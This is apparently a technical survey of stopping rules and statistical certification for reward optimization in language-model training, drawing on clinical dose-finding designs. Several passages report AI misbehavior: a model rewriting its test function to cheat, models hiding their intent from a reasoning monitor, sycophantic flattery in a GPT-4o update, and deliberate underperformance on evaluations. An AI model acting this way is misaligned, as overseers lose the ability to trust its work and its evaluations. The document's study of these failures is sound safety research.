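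Stopping on a plateau does little harm in itself, but a developer who mistakes the alarm for the start of overoptimization may set too low a limit for the next run or blame a harmless proxy.

The same noise also stops runs that are slowly improving. Suppose the true approval rate rises by 2 percentage points per checkpoint from near 50%, and the developer collects 30 labels at each of ten checkpoints. The two-fall rule still stops about 60% of these runs, and the developer may miss most of an 18-point gain. If the rate is dropping by 5 points per checkpoint, a given set of three consecutive scores shows two falls 36% of the time, only about twice as often as when the rate is flat. Two falls are therefore weak evidence of a decline.

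A stopping rule can reduce false alarms by ignoring small drops in the score. But with ten checkpoints and 30 labels at each, it would have to ignore any drop of less than about 35 points from an earlier score to keep the chance of a false alarm near 10% when performance is on a plateau. The declines in the EvalStop simulations were smaller than that. A test that pools labels from several checkpoints can do better, but it has to account for repeated looks at the data, as the sequential tests in the next section do.

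### The best of several noisy checkpoints

A developer can let the run finish and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. This avoids stopping too early, but the winning score is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors checkpoints with lucky labels as well as those with better responses.

Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true approval rate of 50%. With 30 labels per checkpoint, the standard error is 9 points, and the highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. The top-scoring checkpoint therefore appears to have an approval rate of 64%. With five labels per checkpoint, the apparent rate is 83%.

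If all the checkpoints are equally good, any choice is fine and only the estimate of its quality is wrong. If one is better, the developer will often miss it. For example, if nine checkpoints have a true score of 50%, one has 60%, and each gets 30 labels, the developer will pick the better one only a little more than a third of the time.

The developer can easily remove the bias by setting some labels aside, choosing a checkpoint without them, and then using them to score only that checkpoint. Fifty held-out labels give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 7 points. They don't improve the choice of checkpoint, and setting them aside leaves fewer labels for making it.

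### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before true reward can fall. The rule requires no gold labels during the run, but the developer must know how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

The proof is geometric. A policy takes each action in each situation with some frequency, and these frequencies form a vector. Expected reward is the dot product of this vector and the vector of rewards for those actions. The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree.

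Suppose this angle is at most θ, and the next training step moves the policy in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. If the sum is below 90 degrees, the step must increase true reward. If it is above 90 degrees, the step would reduce true reward for at least one reward function that the developer has not ruled out. The developer should therefore stop when

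cos φ < sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of movement, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, the developer stops when the proxy is rising at half its maximum rate. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight toward higher proxy reward. Later it runs into limits, since no frequency can fall below zero, and each further unit of movement gains less. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

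Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops when any possible true reward within the angle might fall, so it also stops many runs in which the actual true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate.

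If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating the angle takes gold labels. As a rough guide, we can treat cos θ as the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. If 50 labels give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. The developer should then stop between 74% and 47% of the maximum rate. A cautious developer would choose 74%. The factor sin θ corresponds to the √(1 − r²) in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee.

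The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, because the vector would need an entry for every possible next token after every possible piece of text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

### Alarms from inside the reward model

A warning signal from inside the reward model requires no gold labels during the run. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers and penalizes information that does not help predict people's preferences. In plots of this compressed space, overoptimized responses lay far from the reference policy's responses.

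The stopping rule groups the current policy's responses into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest reference response. The index is the sum of these distances, weighted by cluster size. Training stops when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its previous changes. The rule can detect a sudden jump but not a steady drift, because it never stops training if the index rises by the same amount at every checkpoint. If each change is double the last, the rule first stops training at the eleventh change.

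The later version, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), uses a statistical test to decide whether each response is an outlier. It computes the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a response lies from the average reference response, adjusted for how much reference responses vary in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if a reference response would lie that far out less than 1% of the time. The alarm is based on the share of responses that are outliers. This share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs that overoptimized.

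They used the alarm to stop a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while it trained against a standard reward model. On two sets of prompts, the stopped model beat its starting point substantially more often than the fully trained model did, and it also did better than a model trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the result depends on how well its judgments match people's.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to label which responses were reward hacking when they validated the alarm. Its instructions listed three failures: heavy repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. The evidence that outliers are bad responses is therefore strongest for these failures. A fluent answer with an invented fact might not be an outlier in the compressed space. The alarm also needs the special reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal space did not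 reliably correspond to bad responses.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a signal used to stop training can become a target. The risk is greatest when the signal is part of the reward. In one experiment the survey describes, models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. A signal that only ends the run puts much less pressure on the policy, but a developer who tries many settings and keeps the runs that raised no alarm is still selecting for policies that avoid it.

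### When the change is sudden

Some failures spread quickly during training. In a coding environment from 2025, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earned reward for solving programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that tested its answers. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. In every run without a countermeasure, it began cheating on a large scale within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in 79% of its responses to new problems.

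With an evaluation every 30 steps, a rule that stops training after two falls in the score would stop it at least 60 steps after the last good score. The developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, but would have wasted much of the run.

For a failure like this, frequent checks are more useful than precise ones. Labeling five responses every ten steps uses 100 labels over 200 steps. If the developer stops at the first cheating response, each check has a 67% chance of catching the problem once 20% of responses cheat. At the original cheating rate of 0.09%, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is about 9%. The rule works because the failure was almost absent at first. If the reference policy already failed 10% of the time, the first check would have a 41% chance of stopping the run.

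### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A stopping rule can't catch a failure that the scores don't measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

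The model then went through several reviews. Its scores on standard test sets generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the good aggregate results and a few people's impressions, and it launched the model.

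The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the user trials look good.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the trial shared a bias with one of the rewards used in training, and more data would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The testers' doubts were more useful, but no rule based on average scores could have used them. A developer could define a harm event based on such a doubt, for example "endorses a bad decision because the user seems to want it", and use 50 gold labels on prompts likely to trigger it.

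### When simple rules are enough

Simple rules are adequate when labels are plentiful. In the EvalStop simulations, about 280 labels at each of six checkpoints were enough for precision and recall of 97% or more. A developer who can check responses automatically, for example against an answer key, can easily collect that many. The rule doesn't assume that harm rises with optimization, and developers don't need a new prior for each newly trained proxy. Fifty labels at each of two checkpoints will also usually reveal a large decline, such as a drop in the approval rate from 60% to 30%.

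Small errors in the stopping point also often do little harm, because true reward changes little near its peak. A developer who cares mainly about average quality may reasonably accept a crude rule, but one who has to keep the rate of a particular failure below a stated limit needs a more careful method.

When computing is cheaper than gold labels, the developer can train to the planned end, save checkpoints often and collect labels afterwards, instead of deciding during the run whether to stop. With the checkpoints as dose levels, an interval design such as BOIN can then concentrate the labels near the limit instead of spreading them evenly and using many on early checkpoints that are almost certainly safe. This approach uses the computing that early stopping would have saved, which was about a tenth of the total in the EvalStop simulations.

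## Limits that hold without a model: sequential tests and conformal control

Sequential tests, like dose-finding designs, start at safe levels of optimization and move up to more aggressive ones. But they limit the chance that the final level is too high without needing a fitted curve or prior.

### Fixed-sequence testing

To certify a level, the developer tries to reject a *null hypothesis*, here the claim that the event rate at that level is at least the target. The *p-value* is the largest probability, if that claim is true, of seeing no more harm events than the developer saw. If the p-value is at most an error limit δ, often 5%, the developer rejects the claim and certifies the level.

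Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use such tests to choose settings for a trained model. The version that suits a ladder is *fixed-sequence testing*:

1. Put the levels in order before collecting any labels, with the most probably safe level first.
2. Label a fixed number of responses at the first level and test it with error limit δ.
3. If it passes, test the next level with the same δ. Stop at the first failure.
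4. Deploy any level that passed.

*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the procedure to recommendation lists, starting with short lists and lengthening them until a test fails.

Running many tests normally raises the chance of a mistake. If 50 independent tests each have a 1% chance of a false discovery, the chance of at least one is 39.5% (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*). The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of tests.

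Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for the number of levels tested. Suppose level 4 is the first level in the order whose event rate is at or above the target. The search stops at its first failure, so it can certify level 4 or any later level only if level 4 passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Certifying levels 5 and 6 as well doesn't raise the chance of error, because it can happen only after level 4 has been wrongly certified.

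The guarantee also holds if harm does not rise steadily. If the harm rates at three levels were 10%, 40% and 10%, the search would probably stop at the second level and miss the third, but the chance of a false certificate would still be at most δ. The developer does need independent labels on prompts like those the model will face, and the order in which levels are tested has to be chosen without looking at those labels.

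The guarantee covers all certified levels at once, so the developer can use the same labels to choose among them. For example, if levels 1 to 3 pass, the developer can deploy the one with the highest estimated utility.

### Testing the example ladder

With 20 labels per level, a 30% target and δ = 5%, a level passes if it has at most two harm events. If the true harm rate is 30%, two or fewer events occur 3.5% of the time. Three or fewer occur 10.7% of the time, so allowing a third event would exceed δ.

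| Level | Event rate | Chance of passing its test | Chance that the search certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (n = 1) | 5% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 (n = 4) | 8% | 79% | 73% |
| 3 (n = 16) | 15% | 40% | 29% |
| 4 (n = 64) | 30% | 3.5% | 1% |

Level 2 is the highest certified level in 43% of searches, the most common result. In 8% of searches even level 1 fails. The average search uses 59 labels.

Level 4 is the highest tolerable level, but its rate equals the target, so no test with a 5% error limit can pass it more than 5% of the time. The 3+3 design passes it 49% of the time. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has to accept a level whose rate is well below the target.

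The search can do better by concentrating its labels on one level. If the developer starts at level 3 and uses 60 labels there, the test allows 11 events, and level 3 passes 82% of the time. That is nearly three times as often as before, for about the same number of labels. But if level 3 fails, the search certifies nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if the developer divides δ among them. With half of δ, the 60-label test allows 10 events, and level 3 passes 72% of the time. The developer can use the other half of δ for a search that starts at level 1, though that search needs its own labels.

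The Bonferroni correction remains useful when the candidates have no natural order. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) generates a fixed pool of prompts from training data, tests each on held-out data with a Bonferroni-corrected limit, and picks the most useful one that passes. On the example ladder, this correction would let a level pass with at most one event in 20 labels, and level 3 would pass 18% of the time.

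The way the p-value is calculated also affects which levels pass. The figures above use exact binomial probabilities, which suit yes-or-no harm events. Hoeffding's inequality, which also works for graded scores between 0 and 1, gives the p-value exp[−2N(θ − r)²] when the observed rate r is below the target θ. For two events in 20 labels this is 0.20, compared with 0.035 for the exact test. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a level with 20 labels would pass only if it had no events.

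### Tests that allow stopping at any time

These tests fix the number of labels in advance. A developer who checks after every label and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5% can wrongly certify a level more than 5% of the time. If the level's true rate is 30%, this happens about 11% of the time within the first 30 labels.

Farzaneh and Simeone explain a remedy based on betting. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each label, bets that the response will be clean. With a 30% target, a clean label multiplies the money by 1 + 0.3μ, and a harm event multiplies it by 1 − 0.7μ, where μ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is 30%, the bet is fair, because

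0.7 × (1 + 0.3μ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7μ) = 1.

If the rate is higher, the developer loses money on average. The amount held when the developer stops is an *e-value*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The developer can check the amount after every label and certify the level as soon as the amount reaches 20 dollars.

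The best bet for a level with a true rate of 15% is μ = 5/7. A clean label then multiplies the money by 1.214, and a harm event halves it. The level passes after 16 labels with no events, 20 with one, and 25 with two. The fixed test allows two events in 20 labels, but this test needs more labels because it allows stopping at any time.

In return, an unlucky start does not end the search. If the true rate is 15%, the money grows by about 6% per label on average, so the level eventually passes, after about 50 labels on average. With the same bet, levels 1 and 2 take about 20 and 25 labels, so the first three levels take roughly 100 in all. Levels whose true rate is closer to the target need far more labels. At a true rate of 25%, even the best bet would need nearly 500.

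*Adaptive Learn then Test* keeps a separate bet for each setting and uses the results so far to choose what to test next. Farzaneh and Simeone tried it on 20 settings of a simulated wireless network, usually testing the uncertified setting whose bet had the most money. With a Bonferroni correction, this method found half as many of the reliable settings in about 335 rounds as random testing found in 2,000. On an ordered ladder, a level is certified once its bet and those at all lower levels have reached 20 dollars. The developer can leave a level at 8 dollars, collect labels at other levels and come back to it.

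The policy must stay fixed while its labels accumulate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses similar bets for models still being trained with reinforcement learning. It warns against running a sequential test afterwards on the outputs those models released. Each training step changes both the failure rate and the score that decides which outputs to release. A developer can avoid this by freezing a checkpoint for each level.

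Labels used in training can't also certify the result. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) makes this point about robots and other agents trained on recorded data, where a method that trains on its safety labels needs a second labeled sample for certification. The same applies to the comparisons used to train a reward model.

### Conformal policy control

All of these tests need labels at each level. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead reuse labels on the reference policy's responses to decide how far a new policy may move. With p for the optimized policy and q for the reference policy, as before, their method deploys a policy with probabilities proportional to

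min[p(y), β × q(y)].

The number β, the *clip*, limits how much more likely the clipped policy can make any response than the reference policy does. A very small β gives the reference policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. To sample from the clipped policy, the system draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability p(y)/[βq(y)], or always if this ratio exceeds 1.

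The developer chooses β as follows:

1. Label responses from the reference policy.
2. Weight each label by the response's probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.
3. Add one imaginary harm event with the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Raise β in small steps for as long as the weighted harm rate stays at or below the target.

Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are badly overrated and always harmful, and that 5% of the rest are harm events. Half of the optimized policy's responses are overrated. With a 30% target, the true limit is β ≈ 18, where 26% of responses are overrated. Now suppose the developer labels 100 reference responses and none is overrated (a 37% chance). The imaginary harm event carries so much weight that the method still stops at about 18. With only 50 labels, again with none overrated, the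 imaginary event counts for more, so the method is more cautious and stops at about 9.

The guarantee, for yes-or-no harm events, is

expected harm rate ≤ θ + max(θ, 1 − θ) × ε.

The *stability term* ε is the average proportional change in the chosen β when one label replaces another. With a 30% target and ε = 0.1, the limit is 37%. A few heavily weighted labels can change β substantially, so ε may be large when labels are scarce.

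The theorem assumes that the reference policy already meets the target and that the mix of prompts stays the same. It also needs exact weights, which require too much computation when the labels come from several rounds of training, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labels, so unlike fixed-sequence testing, it doesn't limit the chance that a particular set leads to a harmful policy.

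Earlier conformal methods assumed that harm only rises or only falls as the setting increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that this assumption matters because it makes the chosen setting stable, and that other sources of stability can replace it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) finds that for m settings and N labels, the possible excess over the target is on the order of √(ln m / N). For six settings, this is 0.19 with 50 labels and 0.08 with 300. These are rough scales rather than exact bounds, but an excess of 19 percentage points would be large for a 30% target.

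Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

- **Medical answers.** They removed claims with low confidence scores from a language model's answers and measured the share of remaining claims that were false. Their method kept this share within the target and retained at least as many true claims as its rivals, including Learn then Test. This experiment set a threshold for filtering claims and did not change a policy.
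- **Choosing training data.** On three datasets, an algorithm chose which records to learn from while avoiding forbidden ones. The method kept violations near the 20% target, and prediction errors were sometimes lower than without the limit.
- **Designing sequences.** A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in an artificial test that imitates protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Targets above 60% slightly improved the search, because it wasted fewer attempts.

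The sequence experiment is the closest to reward optimization, but a computer checked every proposal, and the targets that helped were much looser than 30%. None of the three experiments optimized a chatbot against a learned reward and checked the result with human labels.

The main obstacle for language models is the number of labels. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate reweighting takes about exp(KL) samples in a fairly general setting. By that rule, 50 labels are enough for a divergence of about 3.9 nats, and 300 are enough for 5.7. The summarizer with a divergence of 14 nats would need about 1.2 million. Estimates can be poor even within the limit. For best-of-64, 256 random labels are worth only about eight. With few labels, conformal policy control can therefore approve modest changes, but it will hold a heavily trained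 policy close to its reference.

### HC-RLHF and its cost model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method that tests the policy once, after training. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. It then optimizes helpfulness while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost within a limit, which makes the policy more likely to pass the test. Finally, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost of responses to held-out prompts. If this bound is too high, it returns no model.

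In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. The method allowed a 10% failure rate, and 30 successes are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. A second experiment reserved 4,000 samples for the test.

The cost model scored responses in both training and the test, so the guarantee limits the model's average score, not the true rate of harm. If training finds responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, they will pass the test. The proof also assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of scores but not for a few dozen yes-or-no labels. A developer could keep the pessimistic training and replace the final test with an exact binomial test on gold labels.

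### The price of a small target

The number of labels needed rises steeply as the target event rate falls. If a level's true event rate is 1%, the probability that N labels show no harm events is 0.99ᴺ. This first drops below 5% at N = 299, so a developer needs 299 labels without a harm event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one label shows a harm event, the developer needs 473 labels in total.

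| Target rate | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 33% | 8 |

For small targets, the number of clean labels needed is about 3 divided by the target. Betting doesn't reduce this number. A developer who bets everything on each label being clean still needs 299 clean labels for a 1% target, and loses everything at the first harm event.

The level must also be much safer than the target. If its true rate is 0.5%, all 299 labels are clean only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

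The table helps explain why phase I trials can be so small. Their target toxicity rates of 20% to 33% are high enough for a few patients to be informative. The trials also accept weaker evidence than these tests do. The 3+3 design lets a dose pass with one toxicity in six patients, but a dose with a true toxicity rate of one third causes at most one toxicity in six patients 35% of the time. A developer who copies the size of a phase I trial but sets a 1% target will learn almost nothing about whether they have met it.

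### What a cheap judge can save

A developer can have another language model judge thousands of responses for much less than the cost of expert labels. Its errors may be systematic, so its harm rate can't simply replace the true one. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects it with a few gold labels:

estimated rate = judge's rate on many responses + average of (gold label − judge's label) on a few.

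If the judge marks 25% of 5,000 responses as harmful, and on 100 other responses the gold labels mark 4 percentage points more as harmful than the judge does, the corrected estimate of the harmful rate is 29%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large it is. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the 100 gold labels and depends on how often the judge disagrees with them.

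The table shows how many ordinary gold labels each gold label is worth when combined with such a judge. The true event rate is 30%, and the judge errs equally often in each direction. The full weight uses the formula above, while the best weight relies on the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies.

| Responses on which the judge disagrees | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
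| 20% | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Giving full weight to a judge that is wrong 30% of the time is worse than not using it. Farzaneh and Simeone describe R-AutoEval+, a method that learns the weight from the data. It provably needs no more gold labels than either using the judge at full weight or not using it at all, but this result is for very small δ and may not hold with 50 labels.

In their wireless example, a test with a judge certified 94% of the reliable settings after 80 gold labels, compared with 59% for a test without one. However, they constructed the judge's scores from the true outcomes, with small errors, which reduced the variance a hundredfold at full weight. The judge in the table reduces it by about half.

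Even a perfect judge does not remove the need for gold labels. A corrected score can in principle range from −1 to 2, so the betting test must use smaller bets. At level 3 of the example ladder, a perfect judge would reduce the number of gold labels needed from about 50 to 36 at full weight, and to about 28 at the best weight.

Judges help least when harm is rare. If the true rate of harm is 5% and a judge disagrees with the gold labels on 10% of responses, using the judge at full weight makes each gold label less than half as informative as it would be without the judge. The correction for the judge's errors must also be measured at each level of optimization, because optimization may find responses that both the proxy and the judge overrate, and gold labels on the reference policy's responses would not reveal them.

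### Whether the breaking point can be located

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can determine in advance where optimization turns harmful. They rely on theorems showing that optimization keeps helping if the gap between the proxy and the true goal has a thinner tail than the goal. If the gap's tail is heavier, strong optimization mostly selects for large gaps, and true quality can fall. They reason that people can't write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can know how heavy the gap's tail is. They conclude that developers need to set a firm limit on optimization, for example by stopping early to leave a safety margin.

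They are right if "in advance" means before collecting gold labels. Aouad and colleagues' formula left a hundredfold range for n, and Wang and colleagues' two proxies were equally accurate but failed in opposite ways. Testing up to some level also does not show what happens above it.

But a developer can find a limit by experiment without a formula for the goal, as long as labelers can recognize a harm event. At any level, the event rate is a single number between 0 and 1, and 60 labels provide the same evidence about it whether the proxy's errors have thin tails or heavy ones. A developer can also test whether a level has passed break-even, though finding the peak is much harder. If responses at that level beat the reference policy's in 15 of 20 comparisons, the p-value for "no better than the reference policy" is 2%.

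The argument is stronger for failures that labels miss, such as rare responses that the proxy greatly overrates, which a policy can exploit when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Labelers may also fail to recognize some kinds of harm. The tests also assume that a model behaves the same in testing as in use, but Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

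Without labels, a developer who stops optimizing early to leave a safety margin doesn't know how large the margin is, or whether any is left. Testing progressively more optimized policies, starting from the reference policy, gives the developer some evidence for deciding where to stop, at least for harms common enough to measure.

### The methods compared

The label counts below come from the experiments and calculations described so far. Some of the methods only recommend a level, while others meet the stricter requirement of certifying one.

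| Method | What it promises | Main assumptions | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 design | No stated error rate | Harm rises with level | About 16 on the example ladder, at most 36 |
| BOIN | Settles near the target eventually | Harm rises with level, and a level's rate lies between the boundaries | Works with 50, but settling can take hundreds |
| Continual reassessment method | Settles on the right level eventually | The fitted curve leads toward that level | With 50, right in 59–65% of simulations on a steep curve |
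| EWOC | Limits the average share of labels on levels that are too high | Correct curve and prior | 33 in one drug trial |
| HedgeTune | Finds the best n | Average true reward has one peak across the proxy ranking | About 10 million gold scores in one experiment |
| SEEDA | Keeps average harm during the search near the target | One-parameter harm curve | 900 in simulations |
| SAFE-T | Every level tried is probably safe | The true harm curve fits the prior | 51 in simulations |
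| Two successive falls | No stated error rate | Healthy runs keep improving | About 280 per checkpoint for reliable results |
| Angle-based stopping rule | True reward never falls | A known limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | None during the run, some beforehand |
| Outlier alarm | No stated error rate | Harmful responses look unusual to the reward model | None during the run |
| Chi-squared bound | A minimum gain in true reward | Known correlation between proxy and true reward | Enough to estimate the correlation |
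| Fixed-sequence testing | Limits the chance of certifying any bad level | Independent labels and an order fixed beforehand | About 60 at a level with half the target rate |
| Betting tests | The same limit, whenever the developer stops | Each bet fixed before its label | About 100 for the first three levels |
| Conformal policy control | Keeps expected harm near the target | Safe reference policy, stable choice of β and known response probabilities | At least about exp(KL) |
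| HC-RLHF | Limits the chance of returning a model with a high average cost score | The cost model measures harm correctly | None in the final test, which used 4,000 model-scored samples in one experiment |
| Betting test with a cheap judge | The same limit as without a judge | The judge also scores many unlabeled responses from the same level | At level 3, about 28 with a perfect judge and 50 without one |

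## How dose-finding has failed in practice, and which failures would carry over

Statisticians have simulated these dose-finding designs many thousands of times, and doctors have used some of them on patients for decades. Some failures come from small samples and would occur with gold labels too. Others happened because investigators watched patients too briefly, started at a bad dose or looked for the wrong dose.

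### Average accuracy in simulated trials

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) simulated eleven phase I designs with a target toxicity rate of about 20%. The third dose was always the right one, with a toxicity rate of 20%, but the rates at the second and fourth doses varied across three toxicity curves. They were 4% and 71% on the steep curve, 6% and 42% on the middle curve, and 9% and 34% on the gentle one. The table shows how often six of the designs chose the right dose, and how often they chose a higher one.

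| Design | Right dose: steep | Right dose: middle | Right dose: gentle | Too high: steep | Too high: middle | Too high: gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68% | 49% | 37% | 2% | 19% | 28% |
| 5+5 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| Accelerated titration | 63% | 36% | 27% | 22% | 48% | 56% |
| BOIN | 72% | 59% | 40% | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Continual reassessment method | 76% | 74% | 54% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
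| EWOC | 70% | 57% | 40% | 20% | 33% | 51% |

Every design was less accurate on the gentler curves, where neighboring doses are harder to tell apart. The example ladder is most like the gentle curve, because its event rate changes by only 15 percentage points on either side of level 4. A developer with about 20 labels should therefore expect accuracy closer to 40% or 50% than to 75%.

Some of the newer designs' advantage over the 3+3 design may come from having more patients. The 3+3 design averaged 13 to 15 patients, while BOIN, the reassessment method and EWOC had up to 21 or 24. The 5+5 design, which works like the 3+3 design but with cohorts of five, averaged 23 to 27 patients and was about as accurate as BOIN and EWOC on all three curves.

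Although EWOC is meant to prevent overdoses, on the gentle curve it gave 36% of patients a dose that was too high and recommended such a dose in half of the trials. Its bound limits the overdose rate on average over the prior, so the rate on a particular curve can be higher. The software also lets users raise the bound during a trial, which makes the design less cautious.

Rogatko and colleagues got better results from EWOC. When the true curve had the form EWOC assumes, the average toxicity rate never exceeded 34%, against a target of 33%. They kept the bound at 0.25 throughout and used the 25% quantile as the final dose, which is a cautious choice. Two versions of EWOC can evidently differ quite a lot in risk, so a developer should simulate the exact version they plan to use.

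Other comparisons find smaller differences between designs. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, the simulated trials had four to ten doses and up to six patients per dose. BOIN, mTPI-2, i3+3 (another interval design) and the reassessment method each made the correct choice in 59% or 60% of trials. When a tolerable dose existed, they picked too high a dose 21% to 23% of the time.

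### How much single trials vary

A developer will usually run only one search, and it may go much worse than average. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff simulated trials with 32 patients, six doses and a target toxicity rate of 30%. They compared the continual reassessment method with an *up-and-down* design, which treats two patients at a time. It goes up one dose if neither has a toxicity and down one dose otherwise, ignoring all earlier pairs. If a dose's toxicity rate is p, both patients avoid toxicity with probability (1 − p)². This is one half when p is about 29%, so the trial is equally likely to go up or down at that rate and keeps returning to doses near it.

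Across six toxicity curves, the reassessment method found the right dose in 52% of trials on average, and the up-and-down design in 54%. They differed more in how they assigned patients to doses. On one curve, the reassessment method gave the right dose to an average of 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first, but in 14% of trials it gave that dose to two cohorts or fewer. On another curve, where every trial started at the right dose, the reassessment method left that dose in a fifth of trials and never returned to it. The up-and-down design usually gave the right dose to five or six cohorts.

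To find out why, Oron and Hoff fixed the sensitivities of the 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they entered the trial. The results varied almost as much as before. The first few patients largely determine which dose looks best. The reassessment method then keeps testing that dose, and each new result changes the estimate less than the one before.

About half of the trials that used the reassessment method had assigned the same dose five times in a row by the eighth cohort, and 80% to 90% had done so by the twelfth. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have found the right dose. A developer should not end a search just because the recommendation has stopped changing.

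The choice of prior also had a large effect. When the highest dose was the right one, the same model found it in 29%, 41% or 7% of trials, depending on which of three priors the researchers used.

Gold labels also arrive in random order, so these problems would carry over. The up-and-down rule is one simple remedy for a developer who scores responses offline. In the long run, it would put 34% of cohorts at level 4 of the example ladder and 24% at each of levels 3 and 5. The developer would get labels on both sides of the limit and could smooth them with isotonic regression at the end.

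Oron and Hoff also describe a real trial that went badly. In a study published in 2004, investigators used the reassessment method to test a combination of two drugs for prostate cancer, with six dose levels and a target toxicity rate of 30%. None of the first six patients, treated at level 3, had a dose-limiting toxicity, so the trial jumped to level 6, where three of four patients had one. The trial then dropped to level 4, where five of six patients had one, and returned to level 3, where three of six more did. By then, half of the 22 patients had experienced a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators recommended level 3, although the model's recommendation was level 2, which no patient had received. If they had banned skipping levels, the second cohort would have gone to level 4.

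### The designs that trials use

Most investigators have kept to simple rules. In *Translation of Innovative Designs Into Phase I Trials* (2007), Rogatko, Schoeneck and colleagues found that only 20 of 1,235 cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 used a Bayesian adaptive design such as the continual reassessment method. Li, Zhou and Yan, in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (2024), cite later reviews in which model-based designs made up 5.4% of trials for 2008–2014 and 7% for 2014–2019. In their own sample of trials published from 2020 to 2022, about 10% used model-based designs and 74% used the 3+3 design.

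Investigators were more willing to adopt accelerated titration, which is also a set of simple rules. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) covers 84 first-in-human trials of drugs aimed at specific molecules in cancer cells. Of these, 49% used the 3+3 design, 42% accelerated titration and 7% a modified reassessment method.

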